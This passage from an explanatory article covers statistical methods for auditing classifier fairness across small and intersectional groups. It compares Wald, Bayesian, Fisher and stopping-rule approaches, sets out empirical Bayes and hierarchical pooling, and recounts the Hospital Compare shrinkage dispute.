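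The exact cut-off makes little difference. Ferrara and colleagues counted the violations their procedure found in the Adult dataset across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the data. With a minimum of 1 person per cell, which allows the Wald test almost everywhere, the count was 1,159. It was 1,098 with a minimum of 10 and 1,097 with a minimum of 30. Most of the extra violations at the lowest setting are probably errors of the Wald test, which understates the noise in small cells.

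The following intervals from that dataset are for the gap in the share of positive predictions between a subgroup and everyone else:

| People in subgroup | Wald | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to +0.488 |
| 12 | −0.271 to +0.041 | −0.176 to +0.176 |
| 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the subgroup of two, the Wald interval is 1.2 percentage points wide, narrower than the interval for 1,522 people. This width is consistent with neither person having received a positive prediction, in which case the subgroup adds nothing to the estimated variance. The bootstrap gives the same interval. The Bayesian interval is 68 points wide and doesn't overlap with the Wald interval. A Wald test would show a highly significant disadvantage based on two people.

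### Groups too small for any significant result

The minimum group size for a significant result rises steeply as negative predictions become more common. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if the classifier gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, a subgroup needs at least 35 members before the test can detect a disadvantage.

A calculation reproduces this limit. Suppose all n members of the subgroup receive negative predictions. With a flat prior, the posterior for the subgroup's negative rate is Beta(n + 1, 1), and the probability that this rate is below 90% is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires that probability to be below 2.5%. It is 2.503% with 34 members, just above the threshold, and 2.25% with 35.

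The same limit applies to false positive rates. If group A's rate is known to be 10%, an auditor needs at least 35 actual negatives from group B to show that group B's rate is lower, even if none of them is a false positive. With 20 negatives, no result could show a lower rate, so an audit of this size can find evidence that the classifier treats group B worse, but practically never that it treats group B better.

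Ferrara and colleagues' procedure returns either "violation" or "no significant violation". A subgroup below the size limit always gets "no significant violation", however badly the classifier treats its members. An audit report should list such subgroups separately as too small to test.

### Posterior probabilities as verdicts

An auditor can use the same simulated draws to calculate the probability of any statement about the gap. In the example audit, the Beta(1,1) priors give a 94% probability that the gap is above zero and a 79% probability that it exceeds a tolerance of 5 points. These probabilities are easier to understand than a confidence level, and Bowyer and colleagues count this as a main advantage of the Bayesian approach.

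But much of the 94% comes from the prior. With group A's data and no labels from group B, the probability that group B has the higher rate is already 90%, because group B's prior is uniform. Group B's 20 labels raise it only to 94%. They lower the probability that the gap exceeds 5 points, from 85% to 79%, because 4 false positives in 20 is a much lower rate than the auditor would expect from the prior.

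A prior closer to what the auditor expects gives less extreme probabilities. With a Beta(1,9) prior for each group's error rate, which has a mean of 10%, the probability of a positive gap is 83% and the probability of a gap above 5 percentage points is 56%.

A fixed cut-off for the posterior probability doesn't guarantee a matching false-alarm rate either. Suppose an auditor reports a disadvantage for group B whenever the probability of a positive gap is at least 95%. With Beta(1,1) priors, 400 examples from group A, 20 from group B and a true error rate of 10% in both, the auditor would wrongly report a disadvantage for group B in about 7% of audits. Under the same rule for group A, the auditor would almost never report a disadvantage.

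Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist test for small samples, gives weaker evidence of a gap. The example audit has 44 false positives among 420 actual negatives. If these false positives were distributed at random, the probability that at least four would fall among group B's 20 actual negatives would be 15%. This one-sided p-value is well above the 6% posterior probability that the gap is zero or negative.

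Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that explains the difference. Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with deliberately pessimistic priors. In this audit, these priors would add one imaginary false positive to group A and one imaginary correct answer to group B, both of which count against the conclusion that group B has the higher rate. Fisher's test therefore protects well against false findings, but it misses many real gaps when groups are small.

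### When to stop collecting labels

An auditor who can obtain more labels may want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. The stopping rule principle is a Bayesian justification for this. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the auditor's reason for stopping doesn't change it.

But the principle doesn't prevent frequent mistakes. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 10%, and the auditor knows group A's. The auditor gives group B's rate a Beta(1,1) prior, checks after every label, and stops to report a disadvantage for group B as soon as its probability reaches 95%. Within 20 labels, the auditor wrongly reports a disadvantage in 32% of audits. With a single check after all 20 labels, the figure would be 4%.

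More than half of the wrong reports come from the first two labels. If the first case is a false positive, the posterior is Beta(2,1), and the probability that group B's rate exceeds 10% rises to 99%. The calculation is correct given the prior, but that probability was already 90% under the prior.

A safer rule is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule to tests of language models. By default, it stops a test when a 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. In nine settings, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, with scores that differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

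Those savings came from tests with about 2,000 planned trials each. In a small group, the same rule would mostly show that the auditor needs more data. For a false positive rate near 10%, a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide requires about 680 actual negatives.

Stopping at a fixed width also makes an audit more likely to end on a sample with few errors, because the interval is narrower. With no false positives in 20, the 95% interval under a Beta(1,1) prior is 16 points wide, and with four it is 34. An auditor who stops once the interval is narrower than 20 points would stop after the first sample and continue after the second, so a lucky run of correct answers could end the audit too early. Pilditch has a similar concern about models that rarely succeed at a task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the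 target. An auditor could do the same for groups with very low observed error rates.

Narrow intervals may still miss the true value more often than their stated level suggests. In one of Pilditch's simulations, 94% credible intervals from the model used for binary results contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An auditor who plans to stop early should first simulate the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, with equal true rates in the two groups to see how often the audit would report a gap that doesn't exist.

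### No significant gap is not evidence of equality

The gap in the example audit is not significant, but a test that assumes equal rates can only reject that assumption, not confirm it. The Newcombe interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to +31.8 points, so the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a false positive rate 30 points higher in group B.

To support a claim that the rates are similar, an auditor has to start by assuming that they differ and show that the data rule out a gap that matters. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points in either direction. If the whole interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, the audit supports near-equality. If it lies entirely outside, the audit shows a gap that matters. If it crosses either boundary, the result is undecided, as in the example audit, where the probability that the gap is within 5 points of zero is only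 20% under a Beta(1,1) prior.

Showing that error rates are nearly equal takes far more data than 20 cases. Suppose the observed rates in the two groups were both exactly 10%, the most favourable result possible. If group A had 400 actual negatives, group B would need about 210 for the 95% interval for the gap to fit within 5 percentage points of zero.

Pilditch uses this kind of test to check whether stopping early changes a model's score. With a tolerance of 2 points, two of the three comparisons based on right-or-wrong answers were undecided. Pilditch attributes this to a shortage of evidence, since each such answer carries little information. Both comparisons passed with a tolerance of 5 points, which matched the precision target. An auditor can make almost any classifier pass by widening the tolerance, so it should reflect how large a gap would be harmful.

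### Setting the threshold by the costs of mistakes

Neither a 5% significance level nor a 95% posterior probability takes account of what happens after the audit. An auditor can make two mistakes, failing an acceptable classifier or passing one whose gap exceeds the tolerance. Let F be the cost of the first mistake, M the cost of the second, and q the probability that the gap exceeds the tolerance. Failing the classifier has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and passing it has an expected cost of qM. Failing is cheaper when

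q > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the auditor should fail the classifier when q is above 50%. If passing a harmful classifier is four times as bad as failing an acceptable one, the threshold drops to 20%. Requiring 95% implies that wrongly failing a classifier is 19 times as bad as wrongly passing one. That ratio might be reasonable for a public accusation of discrimination, but not for a decision to delay a medical product while someone labels more cases.

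With Beta(1,1) priors, q is 79% in the example audit, so failing the classifier has the lower expected loss unless wrongly failing it is at least 3.8 times as bad as wrongly passing it. With Beta(1,9) priors, q is 56% and this threshold falls to about 1.3. The severity of the mistakes can't be used to choose between these priors, so the auditor should check whether the decision is the same under each realistic prior.

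The same calculation puts an upper limit on the value of further labels. If either mistake would cost £100,000, failing the classifier now has an expected cost of about £21,000 with Beta(1,1) priors and £44,000 with Beta(1,9). Labels that settled the question completely would remove that expected cost, so no set of further labels can be worth more than that.

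## Borrowing information across many groups

The conclusion of the example audit depends heavily on the prior, which an auditor with only two groups has to choose from outside knowledge. With many groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age band, the auditor can estimate the prior from the data. The observed rates show roughly where error rates lie and how much they differ between groups, and the auditor can use this to decide how far to pull each group's estimate towards the average. This method, called partial pooling, usually makes estimates for small groups much more accurate, but it can also shrink a real gap.

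### Estimating the prior from the audit

In this two-level model, each group's underlying false positive rate is drawn from a common Beta(a,b) distribution, and its number of false positives follows a binomial distribution with that rate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives the same model for a language or vision model's accuracy on many tasks.

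Suppose an audit covers many groups with 20 actual negatives each. Their observed false positive rates average 10% and have a variance of 0.0086, a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points. The average gives the centre of the prior, m = 10%. The weight w comes from the variance, which has two parts. True rates drawn from the Beta distribution have variance m(1 − m)/(w + 1), and sampling noise adds w/n times as much again, so

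expected observed variance = m(1 − m)/(w + 1) × (1 + w/n)

With n = 20, this gives a weight of about 20, so the fitted prior is Beta(2,18). Under this prior, the true rates have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and the rest of the observed spread is noise.

The last step applies the usual posterior mean, (x + wm)/(n + w), to each group. If the two groups in the example audit belong to this larger audit, group A's estimate stays at (40 + 2)/(400 + 20), or 10%, while group B's falls from 20% to (4 + 2)/(20 + 20), or 15%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, whereas a Beta(1,1) prior widened it to 12.5.

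The next table applies both priors to groups of different sizes that all have an observed rate of 20%.

| False positives | Fitted prior, Beta(2,18) | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 12.0% | 28.6% |
| 4 in 20 | 15.0% | 22.7% |
| 20 in 100 | 18.3% | 20.6% |
| 80 in 400 | 19.5% | 20.1% |

The fitted prior pulls small groups towards the average of the other groups instead of towards 50%. In the example audit, it lowers the probability that group B has the higher false positive rate from 94% with Beta(1,1) to about 80%.

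Empirical Bayes uses a single best estimate of the prior. A full hierarchical Bayesian model puts priors on a and b and averages over their plausible values, so its intervals account for uncertainty about the prior. Longjohn and colleagues fit such a model to an image benchmark, using very wide priors on a and b.

Their invented example shows what can go wrong if the prior isn't learned from the data. Model A has a true accuracy of 50% on three tasks, and model B is better on only one of them, a 200-question task where its true accuracy is 52.5%. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, whereas the hierarchical model gives the correct result that B is better. But the prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions and is centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so it already favours B. If it were centred on 50% for both models, the estimated difference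 would be about 0.1 points and the interval would include zero.

### The weight on a group's own data

A normal approximation shows more directly how much to shrink. Suppose true rates vary around a centre μ with variance τ², and a group's observed rate y has sampling variance σ². An estimate that puts weight c on the group's own data is μ + c(y − μ). Its error is c(y − θ) − (1 − c)(θ − μ), and the two parts are uncorrelated, so the average squared error is

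c²σ² + (1 − c)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight on a group's own data, c, is therefore the between-group variance τ² divided by the sum of τ² and the sampling variance σ². If groups hardly differ, or a group is very small, c is close to zero and the estimate is close to the centre. In the fitted example, τ² and the average σ² for a group of 20 are both 0.0043, so c is one half. The Beta version gives the same weight, n/(n + w) = 20/40. The typical error across such groups falls from 6.5 points to 4.6.

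Shrinkage of this kind goes back to Charles Stein, who showed in 1956 that raw estimates of three or more normal means are not the best available. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula with a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true means are. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later explained the formula as empirical Bayes. The improvement is guaranteed only for the total over all groups, so the estimate for any one group can get worse.

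In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) adapt both methods to audits with groups of unequal size. Their James–Stein formula shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion, while their empirical Bayes formula shrinks the estimates for small groups more. They estimate τ² much as Lum and colleagues do, by subtracting sampling noise from the observed variance. If their estimate of τ² is zero, every group gets the same estimated rate.

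They also pool the estimate of the noise. Each group's sampling variance is σ²/n, with one value of σ² for all groups, so a group with no observed errors no longer has an estimated variance of zero. Ordinary intervals around the raw estimates contained the true value too rarely when they used each group's own variance, but had close to the intended coverage when they used the pooled variance.

### Why two groups say little about between-group variance

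The example audit alone can't give a useful estimate of τ². The variance of the two observed rates is half the squared gap between them, or 0.0050, and the average sampling variance is about 0.0041. Subtracting leaves 0.0009, which implies that true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If group B had three false positives instead of four, the result would be negative and the estimate would be zero. With five, the estimated standard deviation would be 8 points. The auditor's conclusion about how much groups differ can therefore depend on a single photograph or patient.

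Adding groups improves the estimate of τ² slowly. Suppose the true standard deviation between groups is 6.5 points, each group has 20 actual negatives, and the observed rates are roughly normal. An auditor would then estimate τ² as zero 52% of the time with two groups, 12% with ten, and 1% with 30. The James–Stein formula in Herlihy and colleagues' study has the number of groups minus three as a factor, so it doesn't shrink the rates at all with three groups and doesn't apply to two.

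An auditor with two groups can still use a hierarchical model, but the prior on τ² will mostly determine how much the estimates shrink. This is the same as choosing a prior from outside the data.

### Tests on intersectional groups

Most experiments with partial pooling use intersectional groups, which combine several attributes. These groups are often tiny, but they share attributes with larger ones. Foulds and colleagues use these shared attributes in a hierarchical logistic regression. The model predicts each group's log-odds of an outcome from its race, gender and, in the Adult data, nationality, then adjusts that prediction if the group's own data justify it. For example, it pulls the estimate for foreign-born Black women towards the prediction from those three attributes rather than towards the overall average.

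They tested the models on Adult and COMPAS by estimating a fairness measure from 1% of the data and comparing the result with estimates from the full data. The measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. The table gives the average error over ten resamples.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Same constant added to every count | 0.740 | 0.485 |
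| Logistic regression without group deviations | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.341 | 0.393 |

On Adult, an error of 2.105 means the raw ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about eight. The hierarchical model reduces this to 1.4. Adding a constant, which is equivalent to a weak prior, achieves much of the improvement on Adult but little on COMPAS. The simpler regression did best on COMPAS, so allowing each group its own deviation isn't always worth the extra noise. Nobody knows the true ratio in these datasets, so the reference value is the median estimate from all the models.

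Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, pool the classifier's scores instead of its errors. They fit a second model that predicts the score from the correct label, the person's demographic group and other information such as blood pressure. They then simulate many scores from this model and use them to calculate each group's false positive rate or any other measure.

They tested this on simulated heart-disease predictions, with true rates taken from a population of five million, and on 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. In the main simulated experiment, with samples of 10,000, at least one version of the second model was more accurate than the raw estimates in all six settings. The gains were largest in small groups. But a badly specified model could be less accurate than the raw estimates. When the classifier's scores depended on combinations of attributes,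 the simplest version had much larger errors in estimating the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

Miller and colleagues also warn that pooled estimates are correlated, which complicates comparisons between groups. In the example audit, the fitted prior's centre has a weight of 50% in group B's estimate but 5% in group A's. If the centre is 5 points too high, the estimated gap is 2.3 points too high. Pooling can still create a false gap between groups of unequal size, although an estimated centre is usually much closer to the truth than a centre of 50%.

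Herlihy and colleagues used the same diabetes records for a larger comparison. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population and drew 20 samples of 5,000. Combining race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Eight had fewer than ten people, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Their method, structured regression, fits the groups' raw rates with terms for each attribute, each full combination and background factors such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty, chosen by testing on held-out data, shrinks these terms. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from the raw rates to a single rate for everyone.

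On six measures, including accuracy and the false positive rate, structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all more accurate than Miller and colleagues' method and much more accurate than the raw estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best in small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. An auditor who wants only point estimates can therefore get most of the benefit from a formula simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet.

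Intervals improved much less. Those from structured regression had close to the intended coverage but were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. Miller and colleagues' intervals were even narrower but missed the true value too often. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to construct intervals for James–Stein and empirical Bayes in this setting.

### Hierarchical models in recent AI evaluation

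Tests of language models have a similar structure, with repeated answers to each question, questions within tasks and tasks within broader domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to such data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of results. The bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount and kind of data. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to such changes.

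Pilditch uses partial pooling across questions but replaces the Beta distribution with a normal distribution on the log-odds, because it was easier to fit reliably in simulations. He also warns that broad categories can hide differences within them. NIST, the US standards agency, finds that well-specified hierarchical regression models give similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently. These models need more assumptions but provide ways to check some of them.

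Few of these studies test for gaps between groups of people. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) tests for them using empirical Bayes with loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of mistake. The paper reports that the test is robust to small samples.

### When pooling hides a real gap

Critics object that partial pooling makes disadvantaged groups look more like everyone else. Suppose group B's true false positive rate is 20% and group A's is 10%. Over many audits with 20 actual negatives in group B, the Beta(2,18) prior gives group B an average estimate of (20 × 0.2 + 2)/40, or 15%, which halves the true 10-point gap. With 100 actual negatives, the average estimated gap would be 8.3 points.

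If the fitted prior were correct, only about 8% of groups would have a rate above 20%. But a fairness audit is meant to find these groups, and borrowing information hurts their estimates the most. In the same study, Herlihy and colleagues compared five commercial speech recognition systems on recordings of 105 people. Black men had the highest word error rates and White women the lowest. Structured regression moved both groups' estimates towards the average, and moved them further when each speaker, rather than each recording, counted once.

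The shrunken estimate can still be more accurate. If group B's true rate is 20%, the root mean squared error of its estimate is 6.7 points with the fitted prior and 8.9 without it. Pooling reduces the error when the true rate is between about 3% and 27%, but slightly increases it at 30%.

Auditors care about false alarms and missed gaps as well as accuracy. Pooling through the fitted prior prevents most of the false alarms but misses more real gaps. Suppose group A's observed rate is 10% and the auditor fails the classifier if the estimated gap exceeds 5 points. With the raw estimate, the auditor would wrongly fail the classifier in 13% of audits if group B's true rate were 10%, and correctly fail it in 59% if the rate were 20%. With the fitted prior, these figures fall to 4% and 37%.

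Pooling can also mislead a reader about the spread of error rates, because pooled estimates vary less than the true rates. Observed rates vary more than the true rates because they include noise. In the fitted example with groups of 20, the standard deviation is 9.3 points for the observed rates, 6.5 for the true rates and 4.6 for the pooled estimates. To report how much groups differ, an auditor should use the estimate of τ, here 6.5 points, rather than the spread of the pooled estimates.

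### The dispute over small hospitals

The same argument arose in medicine over Hospital Compare, a public website run by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The site published death rates after heart attacks, estimated with a hierarchical model that adjusted for patients' health and shrank each hospital's rate towards a single national average. Many hospitals treated so few patients that their estimates came almost entirely from this average.

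Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, concluded that the model understated how much worse hospitals with few patients typically perform. The combined data on these hospitals contradicted the model, even though nobody could disprove its estimate for any one of them.

George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, tested this with 377,615 heart attack cases from 4,289 hospitals. They fitted several models to two years of data and used the next six months as a check. For each of the 1,302 new patients at the fifth of hospitals with the fewest cases, they found five similar patients at the busiest fifth. They then compared actual deaths with the models' predictions:

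| | Small hospitals | Busy hospitals, matched patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Predicted, one national centre | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Predicted, centre depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |

When estimates were shrunk toward one national centre, more than 80% of the difference disappeared. Letting the centre depend on the number of patients restored most of it. George and colleagues call it an illusion that shrinkage can do no harm, since shrinkage improves estimates only if it pulls them toward a suitable target.

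The comparison shows that the original model predicted poorly. It doesn't prove that small hospitals cause the extra deaths, because the matched patients might still differ in ways that the records don't show. A classifier audit could have the same problem. Groups with few labelled examples may also have been rare in the classifier's training data, so it may make more mistakes on them. Pulling every small group towards the overall average would then hide a higher error rate that could be detected by looking at the small groups together.

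### Better centres and checks of fit

One remedy is to give the model information that predicts each group's rate, as George and colleagues did with hospital volume. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, 2020) reports that a white paper commissioned by Medicare's agency and a committee of statistical societies recommended considering shrinkage targets based on such information. In an audit, the predictors could be the group's attributes, its share of the training data or its number of labelled examples.

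Suppose the error rates in an audit average 18% for small groups and 10% for large ones. If the prior for group B is centred on 18% and its weight stays at 20, the group's estimate becomes (4 + 20 × 0.18)/40, or 19%, and the gap is about 9 points instead of 5. This relies on group B resembling the other small groups. If its true rate were only 10%, the estimate would average 14%, creating a false gap of 4 points. The auditor has evidence for the 18% centre, unlike the 50% centre of Beta(1,1), but it can still be unfair to a particular group.

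Checks of fit can show when a prior's centre is wrong. An auditor can rarely test the estimate for one group of 20, but can add up the predictions for many small groups, as George and colleagues did for hospitals. For ten groups with 20 actual negatives each, the Beta(2,18) prior predicts a total of 20 false positives, with a standard deviation of about 6. An observed total of 34 would suggest that the prior's centre is too low for small groups. The check is most convincing with examples that the auditor didn't use to fit the prior.

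Miller and colleagues compare how well the pooled model and a separate estimate for each group predict held-out scores. If the pooled model does worse for a group, they revise it or return to the raw estimate. Herlihy and colleagues instead test whether adding terms for race, age and gender improves the fit. In the diabetes data, these terms helped explain false positive rates, even after allowing for patients' medical history. The terms did not help explain false negative rates, and Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples.

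A report can also print the raw counts beside the pooled estimates. For group B, it would show 4 false positives in 20, a raw rate of 20%, and a pooled rate of 15% with a 95% credible interval from 6% to 27%. Readers can then see that pooling halved the observed gap and that a true rate of 20% is still compatible with the data.
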